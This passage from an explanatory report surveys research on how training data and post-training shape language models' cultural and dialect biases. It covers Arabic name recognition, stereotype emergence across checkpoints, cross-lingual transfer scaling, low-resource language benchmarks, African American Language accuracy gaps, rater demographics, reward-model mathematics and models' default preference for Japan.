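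In Arabic, Llama 3.3 picked out 96% of Western place names but only 81% of Arab ones. In English, it picked out 100% and 99%. To see whether frequency explained the difference, Naous and Xu counted how often each Arab name appeared in mC4, a multilingual web corpus they used because the developers of most of these models keep their training data private. Models did poorly on some names with fewer than ten occurrences and best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000. Accuracy fell for names with more than a million occurrences, much more steeply in Arabic than in English.

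Many of the most frequent names were also ordinary Arabic words. The dish *makloube* takes its name from the word for "flipped", so a model needs context to distinguish the two meanings in Arabic text. In English the word refers only to the dish. Among the most frequent Arab place names, the largest models identified nearly 90% of those with no other meaning, but only about 70% of those that were also ordinary words. Western names are rarely ambiguous in Arabic, because writers spell them by sound and the resulting spelling usually has no other meaning.

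Names that are also words in other languages written in Arabic script caused similar errors. The Moroccan town name Ouazzane, for instance, looks like the Persian word for "weight", so a model trained on both languages learns from text that uses the same letters in two unrelated ways.

Tokenization may make this worse. Accuracy was lowest on names that the tokenizer kept as a single token, and models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which keep more words whole, did badly on them. Naous and Xu think this happens because a name and an ordinary word then share one token. But tokenizers give single tokens to the most frequent words, which are also the most likely to have several meanings, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the tokenizer.

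A count of *makloube* in a web corpus includes every use of the word to mean "flipped", so it greatly overstates how much the model has read about the dish. Audits that count words can therefore make a culture look better covered than it is. The comparison with English is good evidence that ambiguity matters, because the names and texts were the same, but the models had also read far more English in general.

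### Diseases and the people the corpus mentions with them

A group and a disease can appear together often in a corpus even if the disease is rare in that group. In *Cross-Care* (2024), Chen, Gallifant and colleagues made an early attempt to measure what models learn from such co-occurrences. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for racial, ethnic and gender groups in the Pile, a public English corpus. They then had models score sentences of the form "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups by their scores.

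Two of the model families, Pythia and Mamba, had trained only on the Pile. Their scores reflected the associations in the corpus regardless of model size, and differed substantially from actual US disease rates. But Chen and colleagues found usable official rates for only 15 of the 89 diseases. They also could not separate mentions of white patients from mentions of "white blood cells" in their counts, because the software that might have done so was too slow for a corpus of this size.

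Models do not always follow co-occurrence counts. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) compared how often online texts mention each racial group near a disease with the group's actual rate of that disease and with GPT-4's estimate. The texts seldom mentioned Hispanic people near tuberculosis, although their actual rate is high, and GPT-4's estimate for them was also relatively high. GPT-4 may have learned the rate from the few texts that state it outright, which a co-occurrence count weights no more heavily than texts that mention a patient in passing.

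Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, found that 21 of 32 significant differences between groups in the model's predictions ran against the word frequencies in its training notes. The word "refused" was about twice as common in the notes of Black patients as in those of white patients, yet describing a patient as a Black woman made the model less likely to predict it. The comparison is doubtful because Soetan sorted the notes by the race listed in hospital records, which the model could learn only if the note mentioned it. ClinicalBERT is also a small model from 2019.

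*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens with models trained on general web text, testing how readily each would prescribe opioids to different patients. The models trained on medical text prescribed too much for some ethnic groups and too little for elderly people, while those trained on web text showed different patterns. The choice of corpus seems to matter, but the paper describes its effects as often unpredictable.

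### When stereotypes appear during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of when models pick up stereotypes. The study covers more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most of the tests used pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length.

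In OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply within the first 6.82% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable. In a separate run that covers the beginning at finer intervals, the score on the CrowS-Pairs test rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, roughly 1% of the full length. The model was learning to write fluent English over the same period, and Yahia and colleagues suggest that it learned both fluency and stereotypes by picking up which words tend to occur together.

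To check this, they measured how strongly the corpus associates the words in each pair. For words *u* and *v*, they used the pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

Here P(u, v) is how often the two words appear within 40 words of each other, and the product in the denominator is how often they would by chance. If "Italy" and "lazy" appeared together four times as often as chance predicts, their PMI would be 2. If "Italy" and "diligent" appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts, their PMI would be 0. The difference, 2, would be how far the corpus leans towards the stereotype.

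The more strongly the corpus leaned towards the stereotype in a pair, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This correlation was absent before training, appeared within the first 2,000 steps, and remained after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. It held for OLMo 2 and Pythia, each compared with a sample of its own corpus. But it is still a correlation, and a rough one, because the count treats "Italians are lazy" and "the myth of the lazy Italian" alike.

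### What happened when the training data changed

Yahia and colleagues also used sets of models that differ in only one respect. One set is ten copies of Pythia 410M with different random seeds, which determine the starting parameters and the order of the training text. Overall scores differed little, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet, the other main test. But scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. That category has only 72 pairs, so 19 points is a difference of 14 pairs.

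Another set has 25 one-billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of sources and filters. Removing sources had mixed effects on the stereotype scores, though it should have lowered them if the stereotypes came mainly from those sources. Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests.

Mixing two corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma, gave no clear trend either. As the share of DCLM-Baseline rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 25 points, the StereoSet scores were 61.0%, 61.8%, 61.4%, 63.5% and 61.9%. A strict quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points with one starting corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points with another.

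Much of this could be chance. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.2 points, the difference between two models that differ only in seed has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (√2 × 1.2). The fall of 1.9 points is therefore not unusual, and the rise of 3.7 is suggestive at most. The 1.2-point figure comes from smaller models trained on a different corpus, so this calculation is only a guide.

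These experiments also do not show that the data are unimportant, because all 25 recipes draw on similar English text, mostly from the web. If the same stereotypes appear throughout that text, replacing one source with another will not remove them. To test whether word associations cause the preference, researchers would have to change those associations and keep the rest of the corpus the same.

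Post-training had little effect on the scores. In models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes about professions grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen 2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. The team also scrambled the representation of a word such as "Italy", then restored the model's internal state at one point to see how much of the preference came back. In the post-trained version, the pretrained version's state restored the preference about as well as the model's own state did, and the reverse was also true, which suggests that post-training left the underlying associations largely intact.

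Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should deal with stereotypes during pretraining. Their tests don't fully support this, because they measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, and a chatbot that assigns a high probability to a stereotype may still avoid it when answering questions. They also tried BBQ, a question-answering test, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter regardless of the question, which can make a biased model look neutral.

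A more basic problem with CrowS-Pairs is that its scores can be skewed before training begins. A model with random parameters has learned no stereotypes, so it should score about 50%, but OLMo 2 1B started at 21% on the pairs about religion. Something other than stereotypes, perhaps word length, must have affected the result. Its score of 41% after 20,000 steps therefore does not mean that the model is biased against religious stereotypes, because the score had nearly doubled during training.

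The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and the experiments with seeds and data recipes used models with a billion or fewer. Bigger models can make more use of context, so simple word associations may influence them less, but the study did not test this.

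## What carries over to languages and dialects the corpus barely contains

Most languages make up only a tiny part of any pretraining corpus, yet leading models can answer questions in many of them because training on one language also improves a model's predictions in others. Researchers call this transfer. How much transfers depends on the languages and the size of the model, and some things do not transfer at all.

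### How text in one language helps with another

Spanish and Portuguese share an alphabet and many parts of words. A tokenizer will probably split *universidad* and *universidade* into some of the same tokens, so some of what a model learns about the Spanish word carries over to the Portuguese one. The two languages also build sentences in similar ways. For example, both usually put an adjective after its noun, so a model that has learned this order in Spanish should need few examples to learn it in Portuguese.

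Training on one language can improve a model's performance in another that looks nothing like it, if the model represents a text's meaning partly separately from its wording. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found signs of this separation in nine models with up to 12 billion parameters. Yang gave each model several versions of the same English texts, including translations into languages from French to Yoruba, and compared its internal states for each version with those for the original, layer by layer. The states were dissimilar in the first layer, became much more alike in the middle layers, and diverged again near the output, where the model chooses its next word in a particular language. If the middle layers deal mostly with content, a fact learned from English text can help a model answer in Yoruba.

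*LiveCLKTBench* (2025) measures how well knowledge carries over from one language to another. Larger models did better in every model family, but the gains tended to shrink as the models grew. The benefit of size was clear for films and sport, while knowledge about music already carried over well in small models.

Similarity between languages can also mislead a model. Spanish *exquisito* means delicious, but Portuguese *esquisito* means strange. A model trained on a lot of Spanish and very little Portuguese might mistake a complaint about a soup for praise, and more Spanish text would not correct the error.

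### Which languages help which

The largest public study of transfer comes from Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, who carried out 774 training runs on models with up to 8 billion parameters. To measure how much one language helps another, they trained a model on the target language alone for 42 billion tokens and noted its loss. They then trained a second model on equal amounts of the target language and a helper language, and counted the total tokens, T, that it needed to reach the same loss. With T in billions, the helper's score is

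(84 − T) / 42

If the helper language makes no difference, the second model needs 84 billion tokens, because only half of them are in the target language, and the score is 0. If it needs only 63 billion, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the helper language hindered learning of the target language. The team measured 80 pairs of languages this way and estimated the rest from other training signals.

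English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. Close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. A shared script had a larger effect than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script scored −0.23 on average, and pairs with different scripts −0.39. Longpre and colleagues suggest this is because languages with the same script can share tokens.

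Both averages are below zero, so a typical pair of languages interfered with each other even when they shared a script. The two languages have to fit into a model of the same size. For some languages, the "best" helper may only be the one that does the least harm. Urdu scored badly with every other language. Everyday spoken Urdu is very close to Hindi, but Urdu uses the Arabic script and Hindi uses Devanagari, so they share few tokens. Poor or scarce Urdu text could also explain the result.

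Training on one language often helps a second language more than training on the second helps the first. French and Spanish help each other about equally, but Chinese and Persian do not. Across all pairs, the benefit in one direction was almost unrelated to the benefit in the other (a correlation of −0.11). English also seems to gain less from other languages than they gain from it.

To predict a model's loss in a language, the team calculated how much text the model had effectively seen:

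effective text = own text + Σ τᵢ × text in helper language *i* + τ_other × all other text

Each τ is the value of a token in another language, measured in tokens of the target language. If τ for English were 0.05, 200 billion English tokens would be worth another 10 billion in the target language. Text that the model has already read counts for less each time it is repeated. On held-out mixtures of languages, a version that counted only the target language's own text explained 64% of the variation in loss. Adding all other text as a single term raised this to 66%, and giving the main helper languages their own weights raised it to 82%. The loss therefore depends on which other languages a corpus contains, and their total size alone adds little to the prediction. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) similarly found that a combined measure of transfer predicts the loss in English, French, German and Korean,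 in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

### What it costs to add languages

Adding languages can make a model worse at each of them, because they compete for its limited capacity. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. For a model with N parameters that trains on K languages, with D tokens of each, Longpre and colleagues estimate the loss as

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

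The other letters are constants that the team fitted to its results. The positive exponent, 0.11, means that more languages require a larger model. The negative exponent, −0.04, means that each language needs slightly less text of its own as the number of languages grows, because of transfer.

To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. Training compute grows with the product of model size and total text, so it rises about 3.8 times. Training four separate models of the original size would take four times as much compute, so combining them saves little in training, and the larger model takes more compute to run.

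These figures assume there is always fresh text to add. Many languages would run out long before then, even with the 32% reduction. In the study, further training on Hindi and Swahili helped less once a model had been trained on the same text many times. Languages with little text benefit most from transfer. A model trained on hundreds of languages and then further on just one beat a new model trained only on that language, until the training run passed 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

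*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) casts doubt on how much of the curse is due to capacity. When the amount of English stayed fixed, adding more languages did not make models worse at English. Models did get worse when trained on so much text from the smallest languages that its noise began to matter, which the paper compares to a "curse of data quality". This fits the earlier finding that most paragraphs labelled Maltese in one web corpus were not Maltese prose. The results partly agree with those of Longpre and colleagues, who also found only a mild capacity effect. Both studies measure loss in models far smaller than today's leading ones, which have much more capacity for extra languages.

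### How leading models score

The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) compares each language's number of speakers with its number of web addresses. It concludes that models are often less accurate in languages with little text online, but gives no model scores. Other tests from 2026 do give scores, and the gaps they find range from small to very large.

The smallest gaps appear in multiple-choice tests of knowledge. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, which translates exam questions into 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. On MILU, a test of culturally specific knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, it averaged 93.0%. Translated questions may favour a model that learned the subject in English, so tests written in the language itself are more informative. INCLUDE, for example, takes its questions from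 regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.5% on INCLUDE, against 93.2% on Global MMLU. The questions differ, so the 2.7-point gap does not measure how much local knowledge the model lacks.

These averages could also hide a failure, since 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the last one still comes to 94%.

*M-GATE* (2026) gives separate translation scores for ten languages with little text online. The table shows the scores for seven of these languages, for two pairs of older and newer models. Higher scores are better.

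| Language | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Tigrinya | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Dzongkha | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Guarani | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Quechua | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Fijian | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of these languages fell from 0.40 to 0.24 for OpenAI's models and from 0.47 to 0.30 for Anthropic's, mostly because the lowest scores rose. Kinyarwanda hardly improved. Maltese scores higher than Quechua, which has many times more speakers, so the number of speakers does not explain the order. But Maltese is an official language of the European Union, which translates large numbers of documents into it.

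The choice of model often matters more than the language. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), models translate a text through other languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 on languages with plenty of text and 79.4 on those with little, while GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 79.0 to 27.8. *DeepSEA* (2026) found a similar contrast in Southeast Asia. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in the region's low-resource languages, and open models lost much more. The task matters too, since the same Gemini model summarised text almost equally well in every group of languages.

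Even leading models show larger gaps on longer tasks. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) in English and ten other languages. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on its first attempt 14.0 percentage points less often outside English. The gap was 9.1 points when one success in three attempts was enough, and 17.5 when all three had to succeed. The agent can therefore often do the task in the other language, but less reliably. Some of the gap may come from errors in the translated tasks.

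*XLGoBench* (2026) gives models the same algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network, in seven languages, which mostly removes local knowledge as a factor. On easy puzzles, models scored close to 100% in every language. Gaps appeared as the puzzles became harder, and were largest in Tamil and Telugu, probably the two languages with the least training text. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, solved the shortest-path puzzles better in Chinese than in English, which suggests that the gap depends on a model's training data rather than on an advantage of English itself.

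The gap seems to be closing among the leading models, at least for translation. Multiple-choice scores are now too high to reveal much of a gap or much further progress. These tests also cover only a few dozen of the world's roughly 7,000 languages and usually omit those with almost no written text.

### The same problems in two kinds of English

A dialect shares most of its words, grammar and spelling with text that the model has read in huge amounts, so it may be easier for the model than a separate language. Yang tested how models handle a dialect using 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both standard American English and African American Language (AAL), which Yang calls AAVE.

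All eight models in the main test were less accurate on the AAL versions, by 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points, whether or not they could reason step by step before answering. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 55.9% to 50.2%, Qwen 3 8B from 81.1% to 79.6%, and GPT-5.5 from 91.1% to 88.0%, which means GPT-5.5 made about a third more mistakes. Accuracy did not drop on every type of problem. Qwen 3 8B, for example, solved more of the planning problems in AAL.

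Yang then looked for the cause of the gap, starting with tokenizers, which split AAL into slightly more tokens per word than standard English. Yang gave nine smaller models each problem split into single characters. If the usual splitting of AAL words caused the errors, this should have narrowed the accuracy gap. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Tokenization is therefore unlikely to cause the errors when a model is answering. It could still have contributed during training, because these models learned from text tokenized in the usual way.

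Yang next examined pretraining by comparing the gradients of different texts. A text's gradient is the list of adjustments that training on it would make to a model's parameters. Yang expected the AAL and standard English versions of a problem to have similar gradients, and measured similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. These pairs averaged 0.35, while pairs of unrelated problems in standard English averaged 0.57. Yang concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard text.

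The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters in a standard text gave a similarity of 0.36, and alternating capital and small letters gave 0.29, so the measure reacts strongly to unfamiliar spelling of any kind. Two standard problems also share spelling and style even when their subjects differ. A different gradient may only mean that a model would learn something different from an AAL text, such as its spelling and grammar. The gradients also didn't predict mistakes. Across all the models, the correlation between a pair's similarity and whether the model solved both versions was −0.013.

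Unfamiliar spelling does not explain the accuracy gap either. In one comparison, AAL lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, while random noise and machine translation lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23. A shortage of text alone does not easily explain the gap, because the six translation languages included Khmer and Yoruba, which have little text online. Models might treat an AAL construction as a standard one with another meaning, as with *esquisito*. In AAL, "she be working" means that she usually works, and a model that treated it as "she is working" could get a scheduling problem wrong. Rewriting may also have made some problems slightly harder. Yang checked that matched texts have the same meaning in two other collections, but not in the reasoning problems.

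The study also tested ten reward models, which score answers during post-training. They favoured standard English on some types of problem and AAL on others. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage of a model's development. The evidence shows that models treat the two varieties differently at every stage, but because Yang did not train any models, it does not show which difference causes the errors. To find out, researchers could train otherwise identical models on corpora with different amounts of AAL and see whether the accuracy gap changes.

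### More text or more kinds of text

In *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) offer a general account of such gaps. They argue that every language model models some variety of language, whether or not its developers chose one. They define a variety as a population of texts distinguished by who produced them, in what situation and when. English is a variety in this sense, and so are twentieth-century Scottish novels by women. Most varieties contain smaller ones, and a corpus represents a variety well only if it covers them.

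Grieve and colleagues hypothesise that more data improves a model as long as it adds to the variety of language use. If so, ten more years of the same newspaper would help less than the same number of words from letters, conversations and local radio. Past gains from larger corpora don't show whether this is true, because a bigger web crawl usually adds more kinds of writing as well as more text.

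A fair test would have to separate the amount of training data from its variety. Researchers could train one model on 100 billion tokens of news, a second on 200 billion tokens of news, and a third on 100 billion tokens from many kinds of speech and writing. If variety helps more than volume, the third should do better than the second on language varieties that none of the models has seen, such as interviews from a region missing from every corpus. The texts would need to be equally clean and contain equally few duplicates, or a difference in quality could be mistaken for an effect of variety.

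The multilingual studies offer only indirect evidence. Because of transfer between languages, each language needs somewhat less text of its own as others are added to the corpus, which fits the hypothesis. But adding noisy text in the smallest languages made models worse, so the benefit of variety depends on the quality of the text. Both results also concern separate languages, while Grieve and colleagues are mainly interested in differences within one language.

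### New proofs and missing facts

Language models can find results that are not in their training data. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding". Nobody had found a proof before, so the corpus cannot have contained one. The claim that a model can only repeat or recombine its training data is therefore false if it means that the model cannot find anything new.

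In mathematics, as in Go, a model can learn from its own attempts, because a proof follows from definitions and results that are already written down, and a computer can check each step. The same is true of much programming, where tests can check a program. In such tasks, a model can go well beyond the examples it learned from.

A model cannot deduce from other facts what a community calls a queue, which greeting its older people find rude or what it serves at a funeral. Two villages with the same history could have settled on different words. The model can make a good guess from neighbouring dialects, but it has no way to check that guess. It can learn the answer only from training text that records it, or from a person or document that supplies it during use.

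## Who supplies the feedback in post-training, and what it changes

No program can check whether an answer is polite or an explanation is clear, so post-training for such tasks depends on human judgement and, increasingly, on models that imitate it. The people who supply this judgement are a second sample, skewed differently from the web corpus.

### The people who write and rate answers

OpenAI published unusually detailed information about the labellers for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT. It hired 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports a voluntary survey that only 19 labellers answered. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% (probably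 three people) were American. About three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and nearly 90% had a degree.

The nationality of these labellers may be a poor guide to how they judged answers, because those who followed OpenAI's instructions were applying its standards as well as their own. OpenAI chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a rough threshold of 75%, and gave them detailed instructions. One set of instructions said that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. While the labellers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness.

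OpenAI also surveyed the labellers for an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and found that they were more likely to be white and American. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists education and excellent English among the usual requirements for the job. Mire, Aysola and colleagues found little information about who judged the answers in most preference datasets, apart from some documentation of open datasets, developers' technical reports and general surveys of crowd workers (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025). OpenAI's figures describe small projects from years ago, so they are a poor guide to who labels data for current models.

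Users provide feedback too, for example by voting for the better of two answers on a public website. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes the users behind several such datasets as narrow communities who mostly ask for help with coding and other practical tasks. Other datasets take votes from Reddit or Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, or use language models to simulate human raters.

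A model that writes example answers for training another model can pass on its opinions, even when the answers are about unrelated subjects. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained pairs of "teacher" models to take opposite sides on American survey questions, such as those that divide Democrats from Republicans. They then had the teachers answer 5,000 questions from a test of mathematics, common sense or general knowledge, and trained smaller "student" models on those answers. The students' opinions differed in the same direction as their teachers' in every combination of teacher, student and test. A developer who replaces raters with a model may therefore pass on the views of whoever shaped that model.

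### What PRISM found about raters

Most preference datasets do not link a judgement to the background of the person who made it. PRISM was an early attempt to make that link. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same message, and the participant rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity, but the full dataset still leans white, Western and educated, and everyone took part in English.

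Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Kirk and colleagues found that one model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. Some of this difference is noise, because rankings from samples of only 100 people varied a lot.

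PRISM also simulated letting 100 people choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white Americans, their choice suited the American population as a whole at least as well as a representative sample's choice did, but it left non-white people worse off, which an average over all users would have hidden. Even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite among the four they saw, compared with 25% by pure chance. PRISM probably overstates how much people disagree in everyday use, because it asked for most of the conversations to be about personal values or controversial subjects.

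### How a reward model turns judgements into one score

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and dropped the ties, then trained a reward model on the pairs. This is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, the reward *r*, instead of probabilities for the next token. In the usual method, training adjusts the rewards so that the formula

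P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

matches the raters' choices as closely as possible. If 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer B, the best fit is a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, between the two rewards.

The assistant then trains to produce answers with high rewards. A penalty, with a weight β, discourages it from moving far from its starting probabilities. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training, which is equivalent to

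new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

If the assistant starts out equally likely to give A or B, the new odds of A are e^(0.85/β). With β = 1, they are 7 to 3, and the assistant gives A 70% of the time, as the raters would. With β = 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time. InstructGPT used β = 0.02, which makes the odds more than a billion billion to one. Real training stops well short of these odds but shifts the model in the same direction. The effect is like decoding at a low temperature, except that it is part of the model.

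The 30% could be random people who found the choice difficult, or a community whose members all prefer B. Both cases produce the same pairs and the same gap of 0.85, because the reward model is given the prompt and the answers but not the identity of the raters. The pairs also do not record how strongly people felt, so the scores would be the same even if the 70% barely cared and the 30% found A insulting. If the minority among raters is a majority among users, the assistant will almost always give the answer that most of its users like less.

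Pooling works well when a question has a correct answer, such as the boiling point of water, and the 30% are mistaken. But the same procedure is also used for questions such as how to address a mother-in-law, where the right answer can depend on culture.

Liu and colleagues tested how post-training changes the balance of opinions in its data. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups of Americans disagree, and built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters using combinations of three methods: imitating answers, learning directly from preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning. On questions that the training covered, every combination produced a model whose answers were more lopsided than its data. The effect was weakest when training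 ended with reinforcement learning, so the details of training matter more than one would expect from the formula. The effect also shrank greatly when the models reasoned before answering.

Training on balanced data did not always undo a model's existing lean. A second round of imitating evenly mixed answers brought the models back to about even, but training on evenly mixed preference pairs left them close to where they had started. Strongly one-sided models needed a clear majority of opposing examples.

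### What reward models bring from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so its scores also depend on its pretraining corpus. Christian and colleagues had ten leading reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama tended to give higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", than models built on Google's Gemma, which gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". In one earlier comparison of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, the top-ranked word was "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

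Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original pretrained models. They then trained their own reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed as they added preference data, but removing most of it took about 100,000 judgements. A similar gap between models built on Alibaba's Qwen and those built on the other two families remained after 100,000 judgements. One-word answers are a crude way to measure values, and nobody has identified which pretraining texts cause the difference. But the result shows that raters are not the only source of a reward model's preferences.

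Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL). They used rules to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, from mainstream English into AAL. All 17 models picked the better answer less often in AAL, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in mainstream English, but to an answer that gave out a PIN in AAL.

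The reward models also gave higher scores to the mainstream version of an answer, even when the prompt was in AAL. Odd spelling may explain some of this, since the rules produced forms such as "uploat" for "upload". On pairs of texts written by people, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored AAL higher, and two showed no significant difference. These pairs were an unusual test for a reward model because they had no prompts and came mostly from Twitter. Yang's ten reward models also gave mixed results. There is reasonable evidence that reward models score AAL less accurately, but not that they generally give it lower scores. Steering an AAL speaker towards mainstream English isn't always a fault, since some users prefer it.

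### Japan as a default

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested which places models choose when the user names none. They wrote 1,320 questions, such as "What values shape family life?", and put them to eight models in 24 languages, telling each model to pick a place itself. Another model extracted the countries from the answers.

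Most answers were about a country where the language of the question is official, with the share ranging from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. This is often sensible, since someone asking in Greek may well want to hear about Greece. Among other countries, Japan was the most common for five models and the United States for two, while the eighth model had a tie. Across all languages, Japan appeared in only about 5% of answers and the United States in 4%, but in English the figures were 27% and 19%. Answers tended to cover fewer countries in languages with less text in Common Crawl.

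The results also vary by subject. In the same study, Japan fell to third or fourth place for politics and history. *Location Not Found* (2026), a separate study of questions that don't specify a location, found that the lean towards the United States was three to four times as strong for questions about government, infrastructure and language as for those about leisure and culture.

To find out when these defaults arise, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of eight open models, in English only. The table gives averages over the eight models. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread over countries, and is 1 when every country comes up equally often.

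| | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Different countries named | 116 | 149 |
| Entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Questions without a usable answer, of 1,320 | 243 | 13 |
| Answers naming Japan | 148 | 341 |
| Answers naming the United States | 299 | 343 |
| Answers naming India | 146 | 92 |
| Answers naming Russia | 26 | 3 |

The post-trained models named more countries but concentrated more heavily on a few. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues describe a sharp shift towards both Japan and the United States, but the pretrained models left many more questions unanswered. As a share of usable answers, Japan rose from 14% to 26% while the United States fell from 28% to 26%, so on average the added concentration came from Japan.

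For the OLMo models, which have public checkpoints from each stage, most of the change came when they learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. This suggests that the writers of those answers, human or machine, influenced the change more than the raters did. Nobody has shown why those writers would favour Japan. If many developers train on answers from the same few models, a habit of one of those models could spread to the new ones, but this is untested.

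Pretrained models can't follow instructions reliably, so they got a different prompt, with worked examples. This weakens the comparison with the post-trained models, but three of them still favoured Japan and the United States when they got the same prompt.

### Why stereotype scores can stay still while defaults narrow

Post-training had little effect on the stereotype scores in the study by Yahia and colleagues. This seems to conflict with the change in defaults, but studies of a single model, Olmo 3 7B, found both patterns. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) located the parts of the network most involved in social bias and found that they hardly moved across eight post-training checkpoints. In the same model, Japan's share of usable answers rose from 5% after pretraining to 37% after post-training.

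Many stereotype tests only compare two sentences, while a test of which country a model defaults to allows any country as the answer. Suppose a pretrained model gives three countries probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and post-training raises each to the fifth power and rescales them to sum to 100%. The probabilities become 62%, 32% and 6%. The model now picks the leading country more often, but the order within every pair is unchanged, so a test that only checks which of two options is more likely would give the same score.

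Sharpening of this kind can't be the whole explanation, because post-training also changed the order of the countries. Japan was ahead of the United States in two of the eight pretrained models and in five of the post-trained ones. A stereotype test would miss this change too, since it doesn't measure which country a model names first.

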